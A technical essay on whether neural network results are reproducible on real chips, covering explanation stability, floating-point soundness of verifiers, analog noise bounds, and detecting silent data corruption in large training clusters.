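Conventional programs don't always repeat their results either. Suppose a separate task lowers the valve's limit from 80% to 40% when the pressure rises. The limiter checks a request for 60% against the old limit and accepts it, but the limit drops just before the program returns its answer, so the valve opens to 60%. This happens only if the two tasks run at almost exactly the same time, so a test might pass a million times without revealing the fault. Floating-point rounding can also make results differ, for example if a program averages several pressure readings and the result is very close to 6.

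Cankaya's tests showed that a digital neural network chip can repeat its results bit for bit under fixed conditions. A simple network performs the same operations for every input, so its running time is easier to predict than that of many conventional programs.

| Difference | Degree or kind? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Degree | Timing and rounding can affect both, and engineers can control them in both |
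| Number of possible inputs | Degree | Even the limiter has too many to test comfortably, but a camera has vastly more |
| Test oracle | Depends on the job | A network can have a complete specification, as in collision avoidance |
| Tracing requirements | Kind | No weight in a trained network normally corresponds to a requirement |
| Branch coverage | Kind | The branches in the code don't determine the network's behaviour |

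The differences in kind affect how much a passed test proves. The limiter handles 50 and 51 with the same lines of code, so a correct result for one is strong evidence that the other will be correct too. The evidence is much weaker for a neural network, because two pictures that look alike to a person may activate different neurons. Mathematical proofs can cover whole ranges of inputs, though mostly for small networks.

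### What an exact replay provides

An exact replay on a digital chip gives an investigator every intermediate value. Comparing these values with the original records can show where a hardware fault first changed the computation. The investigator can also experiment, for example by covering a reflection in the tank picture and running the network again. If nothing else has changed, any difference in the output is due to the reflection.

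Analog chips may not expose the intermediate values. When currents add up on a shared wire, a converter measures only the total, not each cell's contribution. If a signal passes through several analog or optical layers before it is measured, the outputs of the earlier layers are also unavailable. Extra sensors would add cost and might disturb the signal.

A complete record of a run doesn't always explain the result. If the limiter returned 40 for a request of 50, a replay shows that the pressure was above 6. This explains the result and makes it possible to predict what the limiter will do with a request of 70 at the same pressure. A replay of the camera network might show that neuron 812 had a value of exactly 3.7, but that doesn't help predict how the network will respond to the next picture.

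Some of a neural network's intermediate values are meaningless noise, which an exact replay would still reproduce. In *Conservative & Aggressive NaNs Accelerate U-Nets for Neuroimaging*, Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2026) took a network that labels regions in brain scans and ran it ten times with tiny random rounding errors. About two-thirds of the values inside the network had no stable digits. The final labels were still accurate because the noise was mostly in the background of the scans.

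Even with full access to a network, several explanations of how it works may fit the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "A without B" or "B without A". The researchers tested two candidate methods by changing values inside the network and comparing the effects with each method's predictions. Both methods matched perfectly, and each matched in several different places in the network.

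The problem may be less serious than the number of explanations suggests. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five language models for the circuit, or set of internal connections, that copies a word from earlier in a text. They ran 75 searches with common and rare words. The circuits looked different, but those found with one group of words generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An investigator could therefore repeat the search and keep the connections that appear most often. But copying a word is a narrow task, and the study doesn't show that this method would work for a medical diagnosis or a legal argument.

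Experiments that change one internal value at a time can also miss values that matter. If the output depends on a × b and b is zero, changing a has no effect, although a matters whenever b isn't zero. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses such cases in idealised networks.

### Repeatable networks with different explanations

*Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (Leventi-Peetz and Östreich, 2022), a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, tested whether repeatable networks have consistent explanations. It compared two pretrained image networks, Inception V3 and Xception, using Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the parts of a picture that contributed most to a chosen label.

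Each network gave almost the same results on two GPUs and three ordinary processors. The paper's tables show differences starting at the fourth or fifth decimal place, so the results weren't bitwise reproducible, although the paper calls them identical.

The two networks agreed much less. In a picture of a spaniel and a kitten, both chose "cocker spaniel" as the most likely label and highlighted the dog's head. For "Persian cat", Xception highlighted the cat's head but Inception highlighted the paws. When the researchers cut the paws out of the picture, Inception's probability for the cat rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, and its heatmap moved towards the cat's head. (The paper's text gives 30%, but its table gives 3.0%.) Xception's heatmaps stayed much the same, but they were also nearly identical for different breeds of dog, so they didn't show how the network told the breeds apart.

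The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye and used only a few pictures, so the experiment can't show how often the two networks disagree. But it does show that an explanation can be repeatable and still make little sense.

They then trained two small networks on 2,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with fixed random seeds and TensorFlow's deterministic settings. Repeating the training on the same machine now gave the same network and the same heatmaps, but training on a different machine did not. The simpler network reached 84.9% accuracy when trained on a GPU and 83.6% when trained on an ordinary processor, with completely different weights. Given a photograph of a chow dog, the GPU-trained version classified it as a dog with 88% confidence, while the other classified it as a cat with 76% confidence, and the heatmaps also differed.

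The second network, a small version of Xception, was repeatable only on ordinary processors. Making it repeatable on a GPU meant replacing so much of the network that the result had little in common with the original.

A different label for one photograph isn't surprising at this level of accuracy, since the two versions of the simpler network could disagree on as many as 31.5% of pictures. The experiment is better evidence about deterministic training, which removed variation between runs on one machine but didn't make different machines agree or make the heatmaps more sensible. Open-1B later showed that software can make training match across machines, though it slows training considerably.

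Reproducibility helps investigators find the causes of a network's decisions, because they can change one thing at a time. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich argue that it is necessary, but researchers can instead average over many runs, as they do in other experimental sciences.

Later studies measured how much explanations change when researchers retrain a network with different random seeds. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that heatmaps from ten versions of an image network had a correlation of about 0.85. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), four versions of a network that plans delivery routes agreed on the most influential stop only about half the time. Many stops had nearly equal influence, so a small change could alter which one ranked highest. An explanation that names only the top cause is therefore more likely to change with retraining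 than a map showing the influence of every cause.

### Do small numerical changes alter explanations?

Small changes in rounding seem to have little effect as long as the input stays the same. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a language model's intermediate values. The probes classified film reviews as positive or not and text messages as spam or not. Changing the batch size or number format altered only 0.076% of their classifications on prompts. In FP32, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 classifications.

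The results were different once the models began generating text, because rounding sometimes led two runs to produce different words. In those cases 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with only 0.12–0.15% where the words were the same. The probes were stable, but the text they were applied to had changed. This is good evidence that simple probes are stable, though it doesn't show that more detailed explanations are equally stable.

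Storing weights with fewer bits is a much larger change because it alters the network itself. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) did this to five image networks and compared explanations of their outputs with those for the original versions. They produced the explanations with Grad-CAM and with LIME, which repeatedly alters parts of a picture and records how the output changes. A correlation of 1 between the two versions' explanations means the explanation didn't change.

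| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, so an engineer who checked nothing else would have missed these changes. The changed explanations may still describe the compressed networks reasonably well. When Rabbi and colleagues removed the parts of a picture that an explanation ranked highest, the compressed networks generally lost about as much confidence as the originals did. An engineer should produce explanations from the version that will run on the chip, not from the original.

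The explanation method can add variation of its own. LIME makes random changes to the input, so *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) recommends repeating such methods with different seeds and measuring how well the results agree. Explanations can also vary with the software package. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared five methods across packages, using a network that reads heart recordings. Four gave identical explanations across packages, but Integrated Gradients gave different ones for the same network and recording. An investigator who wants to reproduce an explanation therefore has to record the explanation software, its version and its random seed, as well as everything needed to replay the network.

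## Does a proof about a network hold for the chip that runs it?

A proof about a network may not hold for the chip that runs it, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and the chip rounds. The danger seems small in 32-bit arithmetic, at least for networks trained to resist small changes in the input. In one test of three such networks, a search found no false proofs for the sizes of input change that researchers normally use. Some verifiers now allow for rounding, but they certify fewer inputs. For an analog chip, a proof depends on a model of how much the circuits vary.

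### What a verifier proves

A network verifier is a program for proving that a network has some property for every input in a range. The usual property is robustness, which means that the network assigns every input within a distance e of a given input x the same class as x. To prove this, the verifier must show that the margin, the score of x's class minus the highest score of any other class, stays above zero for all of those inputs.

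A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven holds. It is complete if it can prove every property that holds. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, and one that approves everything is complete but not sound.

The simplest sound method is to calculate an interval, a lowest and highest possible value, for each neuron in turn. Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

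margin = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x)

At x = 1 the margin is 2 − 1 = 1. The table shows the intervals for two distances.

| | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| First neuron | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Second neuron | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Margin calculated from the intervals | 0.4 to 1.6 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| True margin | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

For e = 0.2, the calculated margin is always positive, so the network is robust. For e = 0.4, the method must return "unknown", although the true margin never falls below 0.6. The calculated lower bound is −0.2 because the method subtracts the second neuron's highest value from the first neuron's lowest, and these occur at different inputs. Interval bounds are therefore sound but not complete.

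Many verifiers deal with this by dividing the problem into smaller ones. If the verifier splits the input range at 1, the calculated margin is 0.2 to 1.4 in the lower half and 0.6 to 1.8 in the upper half, which proves robustness for e = 0.4 as well. A large network may need an enormous number of splits.

### What one sum can do to a proof

These calculations concern the ideal network f(x), while the chip computes r(x; E). Szász and colleagues call a verifier practically sound if its guarantee covers r(x; E), including every output that a randomly varying environment could produce. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own arithmetic, but only to get correct bounds on f(x).

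A sum of three numbers can show the problem. In double precision, a 64-bit format, the representable values just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart.

- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³.
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, the exact answer.

Suppose a verifier has to prove that this sum is greater than 0.5. If it cancels the large numbers before adding 1, it never has to round and gets the interval [1, 1]. The proof is correct for f(x), but a chip that adds from left to right returns 0.

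The verifier avoids this mistake if it adds in the same order as the chip. Since 2⁵³ + 1 doesn't fit the format, the verifier rounds the lower bound down to 2⁵³ and the upper bound up to 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves an interval from 0 to 2. This includes the chip's answer, so the verifier correctly reports that it has no proof.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the chip's output if the verifier performs operations in the same order as the chip, with the same number format and rounding. If the chip might use any order, a verifier that follows just one can miss a possible output. The verifier could instead search for the order that gives the lowest result, but there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. Simple rules, such as adding from largest to smallest, don't always find the lowest result, and they suspect that no fast method does.

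More advanced verifiers pass formulas instead of plain intervals from layer to layer. This tightens their bounds but doesn't solve this problem, because the formulas reduce to interval arithmetic for a sum of fixed numbers.

Szász and colleagues also built test networks whose behaviour depends on the arithmetic, and each of the eight verifiers they tried missed some of it. A few did better than others, partly because their bounds happened to be wide enough.

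A deterministic chip makes a practically sound proof much easier. The fixed-order kernels described earlier would give a verifier a known order of operations to follow. The verifier would also have to copy details such as the way tensor cores cut off digits.

### How often does rounding make a proof false?

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, made the first systematic search for proofs that rounding had made false. They darkened 64 test images until a complete verifier could only just prove them robust, then looked near each one for an image that real software put in a different class. They tried this with five ways of computing the network's convolutions and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. With the Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors than the others, they found one in 32 of 64 cases.

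Because Jia and Rinard chose borderline images, their result doesn't show how often proofs fail for ordinary ones. It does rule out the easy fix of proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Rounding errors differ from network to network, so such a small margin isn't guaranteed to be enough.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, seemed safer because it rejected the borderline cases in which rounding could change the result. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but for none of the darkened versions.

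Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether loose bounds are enough protection. The method uses a single number L, chosen so that the margin never changes between two inputs by more than L times their distance apart. It certifies an input if the margin there is greater than L × e. In the two-neuron network, one neuron changes at most twice as fast as x and the other at most as fast as x, so L = 3 is safe. The margin at x = 1 is 1, so the check passes for e = 0.2, where L × e is 0.6, but fails for e = 0.4, where L × e is 1.2.

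Murray used an existing certifier that does this check in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself. The three networks were trained specifically for robustness and ran in 32-bit arithmetic. They classified handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The standard distance for the digits was 0.3, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 1% of the full brightness range.

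At the standard distances, Murray searched around each certified test image for an image that the network classifies differently, and found none for any of the three networks. False certificates appeared when the search could use any input and any distance, but only at distances of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Two different images with ordinary 8-bit pixels are at least 1/255 apart, roughly 2,000 times the largest of these distances.

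The distances depend on the number format. When Murray ran the networks entirely in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at distances of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. These are still well below the standard distances, but the largest are big enough to separate two ordinary images.

A search can miss errors, so this doesn't prove that the certificates are right. It is still good evidence that rounding is a minor problem for networks like these, because the rounding errors were tiny and most images passed the check by a wide margin. This is compatible with the result of Szász and colleagues, who built their test networks deliberately. Murray also found that someone who controls the weights can cause false certificates at the standard distances for between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certified test images. An engineer who trained the network therefore has less reason to worry about rounding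 than one who received it from a stranger.

### Adding rounding to the proof

Choosing a larger L doesn't solve the problem. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no multiple of their distance will always cover it. Murray therefore keeps L as it is and subtracts two separate allowances for rounding. An input passes if

margin at x − L × e − R₁ − R₂ > 0.

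R₁ bounds the rounding error at x, where the computed margin may be too high. R₂ bounds the error at any other input within e of x. In the two-neuron network with e = 0.33, the ordinary check passes with 0.01 to spare. If R₁ and R₂ are each 0.01, the new check fails.

Murray calculates the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by at most a certain factor, and it adds rounding error of its own. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

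The limit for each sum depends on how many numbers it contains and how large they are, but not on their order. For the three-number sum above, the standard limit is about 2 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 4, so the chip's answer must lie between −3 and 5. This interval is wider than the one from 0 to 2, but it holds for every order of addition. Murray's approach thus avoids the search for the worst order, provided that the chip rounds every operation to the nearest value. (The computer-checked version of Murray's proof covers only left-to-right sums.)

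The price is that fewer inputs pass. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Task | Rounding ignored | Rounding limits added | Limits tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
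| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the size of the input numbers, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the distance e. The size of the network doesn't explain it, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 points. Most of the CIFAR-10 loss probably comes from cautious limits rather than from real errors, since Murray's search refuted none of the CIFAR-10 certificates. To tighten the limits, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measured how far the two results differed.

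Murray also tested ERAN, an older tool that allows for rounding, and counted the CIFAR-10 images that each tool both certified and classified correctly. Allowing for rounding lowered ERAN's share from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's set-up undercounted ERAN's rounding errors. The share for Murray's own tool fell only from 35.95% to 27.52%. In 64-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding lowered neither tool's share.

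Neither tool certified any input in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limitation because large networks usually run in 16 bits or fewer. Murray suggests that modelling the wider running totals that accelerators keep would make certificates possible again. The tests ran each network one operation at a time on an ordinary processor instead of an accelerator, partly because TensorFlow's 32-bit software replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray leaves specialised GPU kernels to future work.

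### Checking the program code

Another approach is to write the network as a C program and check it with tools for ordinary software. The program specifies the number format and the order of operations, so the verifier can analyze the actual calculation.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example using the function SoftSign, which divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A proof that assumed the output never falls would therefore be wrong for this program.

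Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 examples with known answers, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools got 11% right and 3% wrong and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC solved the most, with 371 correct answers, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo made the most dangerous mistakes, declaring ten unsafe examples safe.

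The tools did best on single layers, where they solved 42% of the examples on average. They solved fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks, although the largest network had only about 170,000 weights.

Some of the errors came from mathematical functions such as exponentials, whose code the verifiers didn't have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code, almost all of CBMC's wrong answers on the affected examples disappeared. But the extra code gave the verifiers more to analyse, and some then solved fewer examples.

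ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 examples correctly but got ten wrong, while its 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114. Even a perfect tool would prove something only about the C program. If a GPU library runs the same network but adds the numbers in a different order, the proof may not apply.

### Fixed-point networks

A verifier can match the chip exactly if both use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with a fixed scale. Jia and Rinard suggest choosing the scale so that rounding removes any remaining errors. For example, if all of a layer's inputs are multiples of 1/8 and its weights are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum is a multiple of 1/128. If the chip's error is always less than half of 1/128, or about 0.0039, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact answer.

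Integer additions normally give the same result in any order, so the verifier doesn't need information about which kernel will run, but it still needs the chip's rules for overflow and rescaling.

Fixed-point networks had a reputation for being harder to verify than ideal ones. Checking an ideal network against linear limits on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete, which means roughly that a counterexample is easy to confirm but every known method can take impossibly long to find one. An earlier result placed a version of the fixed-point problem in a class thought to be harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute the extra difficulty to the properties being checked, which could refer to individual bits, rather than to the fixed-point arithmetic. They prove that the fixed-point problem is also NP-complete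 when the limits are linear and the number of bits is fixed.

This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that verifiers will be equally fast in practice. But it removes a theoretical reason for verifying the ideal network instead of the one that will run.

### What could a proof say about an analog chip?

If an analog chip's noise follows a bell curve, even an absurd output has a tiny probability, so it belongs to r(x; E). A practically sound verifier could then never prove the chip safe. A useful proof has to either assume that the noise stays within a chosen range or state the probability that the chip is safe.

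In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) simulated an analog neuron and found that two properties of its transistors explained most of the variation between manufactured chips. They then calculated bounds on each network's output that hold whenever both properties are within one, two or three standard deviations of their design values. This took seconds, whereas simulating 1,000 random chips took up to a day. The table shows the percentage of test inputs for which they could prove the answer correct.

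| Network | No variation | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| Digits, simple network | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

A wider range covers more chips, but the verifier can prove fewer answers. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues say that two standard deviations cover about 95% of chips, but that figure applies to a single property. If the two properties vary independently, both are within the range on only about 91% of chips. The proofs also rely on a simulated circuit, and they leave out electrical noise and differences between neighbouring transistors.

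Engineers can use quantitative verification to state a probability instead. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the aim as proving that a property holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. Unlike the result of ordinary testing, this claim has to follow from the laws of probability. A smaller δ takes longer to establish.

Such a claim is only as accurate as the noise model behind it. In the two-neuron network with e = 0.2, the lowest true margin is 0.8. If the chip adds bell-shaped noise to the margin with a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin falls below zero in at most 0.003% of runs. If the standard deviation is 0.3, that limit rises to about 0.4%, more than 100 times higher. Both calculations are valid, so only measurements of the chip can show which figure applies.

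Random tests can estimate how often a chip fails, but they give little information about how bad the worst failure is. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated an optical processor with 32 settings that could each vary within a tolerance. For each of 120 trained models, they searched for a device that met every tolerance but had a large error. The device they found had an error 1.08 to 3.10 times the largest among 200 random devices. No device in a sample of 1,000 had an error as large, which means that such devices make up at most about 0.37% of the total.

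The gap can be much wider in memory chips, which have far more parts that can vary. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searches that combined small, permitted errors in the stored weights until a network got almost every answer wrong. None of 100,000 random simulations came close to this result.

Whether such a combination matters depends on how the errors arise. If it requires 100 independent cells to all err in the harmful direction, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰, and an engineer can ignore it. But a change in temperature may shift many cells together, which makes a calculation that assumes independence invalid. Qin and colleagues consider the worst case too rare to be a practical design target. They suggest reporting the accuracy that at least 99% of chips achieve.

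A statement of probability also has to specify whether it covers noise fixed at programming or noise that recurs in operation, a distinction that *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* draws. A failure probability of 1% could mean that one chip in 100 always gets a certain input wrong, or that every chip gets it wrong in one run out of 100. In the second case, if the errors in separate runs are independent, running the input three times and taking the majority answer cuts the 1% to about 0.03%. Repetition doesn't help in the first case, because a chip with the wrong weights stored in it would give the wrong answer all three times.

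## Why does non-reproducible behaviour make assurance harder?

Non-reproducible behaviour makes assurance harder because a different result no longer shows that something has changed. If a working chip always returns the same bits for the same input, one mismatch can reveal a bad update or a broken circuit. Engineers may need thousands of runs to notice the same problem on a chip whose results vary anyway, and they may never learn what happened in one particular run. They can still use statistics to put an upper bound on the failure rate. For example, 3,000 independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. The EU's AI Act and the main hardware safety standards don't require exact repetition.

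### Checking an update

Suppose a clinic uses a network to sort X-rays into normal and suspicious, and the chip's maker releases a new driver. If the chip's results are repeatable, an engineer can run 1,000 stored X-rays before and after the update and compare the outputs. If every bit matches, the update hasn't changed the results for those X-rays. If 20 outputs differ, the engineer knows which 20 to look at.

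On a noisy chip, nearly all the outputs differ slightly each time, and a few borderline X-rays may change category even if the new driver does exactly what the old one did. The engineer has to compare error rates instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 X-rays per version, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. Even then, comparing error rates would miss an update that corrected errors on ten X-rays and introduced errors on ten others, because the overall rate would stay the same.

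Exact comparison has the opposite weakness, because it also flags harmless changes. The CUDA update that shifted hidden states in Cankaya's tests would have failed any hash comparison, but this failure wouldn't show that the answers had got worse. The engineer would still have to test accuracy, though on a repeatable chip that takes only one run per X-ray.

### Silent data corruption

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. The usual causes are manufacturing defects and wear. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory, but the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that they don't cover the circuits that do the arithmetic. Meta (2025) reports about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of radiation flipping bits. A silent fault may appear only with certain data, voltages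 or temperatures.

Companies that train large models have measured the problem in different ways. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026) monitored training jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026) classified the unexpected interruptions of a recurring training job at Meta. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of language models, gives the share of training steps that the system repeated because some values looked suspicious.

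| Source | What it covers | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs |
| Salpekar and colleagues | A job on about 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions (5.5% of the total) from silent corruption or other numerical errors, traced to seven servers |
| *Gemini 2.5* | One training run on Google's TPUs | 0.25% of steps repeated, of which 6% involved real hardware corruption |

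ByteDance's figures amount to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. In *Gemini* (2023), Google similarly expected corruption to affect training on its own chips every week or two. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Lei and colleagues later found one more faulty GPU by other means and can't rule out others, so the true rate may be higher.

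### Finding the bad chip

A faulty chip is hard to find because the chips in a large training job share their results. Wang (2026) explains in *SCOUT* that once a wrong number enters a shared total, every machine receives that total, and nothing in it identifies the source. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues' investigations of such problems took several hours to several days.

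Normal variation can also be larger than the effect of a fault. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same training task on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs including a faulty one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs changed the training loss, which measures the model's errors, more than including the faulty GPU did. An engineer couldn't have identified the group with the faulty GPU from the loss alone.

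Deterministic replay removes this variation. Zheng and colleagues' system, which ByteDance uses in production, works as follows:

1. After a suspicious event, the engineers reload the last saved state and divide the cluster into two copies of the training job, which process identical data.
2. The software compares hashes of the numbers that pass between stages of the network. With deterministic kernels and a fixed order of communication, healthy copies match exactly, so a mismatch points to a small group of GPUs.
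3. The engineers remove that group and restart training on the remaining machines.
4. They replay the same step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, compare the results layer by layer, and trace the earliest difference to one GPU.

The system has handled 40 incidents. In the production cases, the last step, confirming which GPU was faulty, took less than an hour. Deterministic training changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. This approach has much less overhead than Open-1B's method, probably in large part because the copies run on the same kind of GPU.

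When a step looks suspicious, Google's engineers immediately replay just that step and compare checksums from each chip. This identifies a faulty chip within a few minutes, which could take many hours on earlier runs. About 94% of the replays in the table were false alarms, and the engineers could dismiss them quickly because a healthy chip returns the same numbers when it repeats a step.

Software errors can cause a mismatch, as can faulty hardware. Poolside, the company that trained the Laguna models, regularly compares hashes of the weights held by different copies of a model. These comparisons helped catch defective GPUs and also exposed errors in the training software. Lei and colleagues traced one mismatch to a program that wrote data in the wrong place.

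### Faults that don't repeat

Hardware faults are often not repeatable, even on a deterministic chip. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs started from the same saved state. The loss jumped in six of them, but not always at the same step.

Replay can still detect a faulty chip's errors because healthy chips give repeatable results. If a faulty chip errs in one run out of 50, an engineer needs about 149 replays on that chip for a 95% chance of seeing another error. But if the operator saved hashes during the original run, one replay on a healthy chip is enough to show that the original result was wrong. Lei and colleagues' system applies this idea during training, which often computes some values twice to save memory. The software stores a short fingerprint of the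 first result and compares it with the second. In production, the whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

Repeated testing is impractical for rarer faults. Among the faulty GPUs at ByteDance, the error rate per replay ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. Closer monitoring can also make a fault harder to reproduce. When Zheng and colleagues recorded more intermediate values, two faulty GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the recording changed the timing inside the chip.

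Some detectors avoid a full replay by adding up the results of a matrix multiplication in two ways. The totals should agree apart from rounding, so a large difference suggests a fault. To decide how large a difference to flag, an engineer has to know how much the totals differ on a healthy chip. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) therefore began by confirming that one Tesla T4 GPU repeated all 44 test operations bit for bit, so any difference between the totals had to come from rounding, not from a change of kernel. The paper warns against assuming other hardware would behave the same way.

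Even repeatable rounding can hide small faults. Lei and colleagues inserted artificial errors into a training job and tried to detect them using totals. Errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be detected as reliably when the totals were computed in BF16, a 16-bit format, as when they were computed in 32 bits.

On an analog chip, an engineer has to distinguish a fault from noise that changes with every reading. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4% of the largest output and a damaged cell shifts the result by 1%, the engineer would have to average about 125 readings for an 80% chance of noticing the shift, and would need to know the correct average beforehand. On a digital chip, the engineer would need only one comparison if the fault were present at the time.

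### Neutrons and a chip that learns

Faults are harder to recognise in a chip that changes its own weights, because a changed weight could result from damage or learning. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test such chips for use in space and aircraft, where radiation can flip stored bits. The team had tried the method in a neutron beam by May 2026. They used ODIN, an open-source spiking processor, on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits users can configure after manufacture). The processor's task was to recognise handwritten digits.

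To count the errors, the team switched learning off and compared the weight memory before and after exposure. They found 492 flipped bits in just over seven hours and attributed them all to the beam, since nothing else could have changed the weights. The network used only about 4% of the memory, so roughly three flips an hour affected weights it used.

Dividing the 492 flips by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the memory's cross-section, 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm². An engineer can multiply this by the neutron rate at another location to predict how often bits will flip there, assuming the neutrons at both locations have similar energies. At 1,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the memory would have about one flip every 27 years.

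Learning can hide this kind of damage. Nijsink and colleagues used the flip rate they had measured to simulate much longer exposures. In the longest tests, networks that kept learning tended to stay more accurate after several rounds of damage than networks with fixed weights. The bits still flipped, but the learning rule adjusted the weights, which made up for some of the harm. A test that measured only accuracy might therefore pass a damaged chip.

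Learning could also amplify a fault by adjusting healthy weights in response to a wrong signal. The beam results are compatible with this but don't demonstrate it. In runs of about 20 minutes, accuracy stayed near 82% with or without learning. In six longer runs of more than four hours each, all with learning on, accuracy fell sharply in two. The researchers suspect that faults outside the weight memory caused the drops. Without equally long runs with learning off, we can't tell whether learning made these failures worse. With only six runs, the failure rate could also be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

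The paper suggests that learning could provide protection with fewer hardware resources than storing three copies of each weight and taking a majority vote. Triple storage would increase the memory from 36 to 108 kilobytes, while learning needs no extra memory and about 21% more of the FPGA's logic blocks. But a majority vote can also show which copy was wrong, whereas learning compensates for a fault without recording it. An operator could instead detect damage by setting aside some memory that the learning rule never touches, since any change there would have to be damage.

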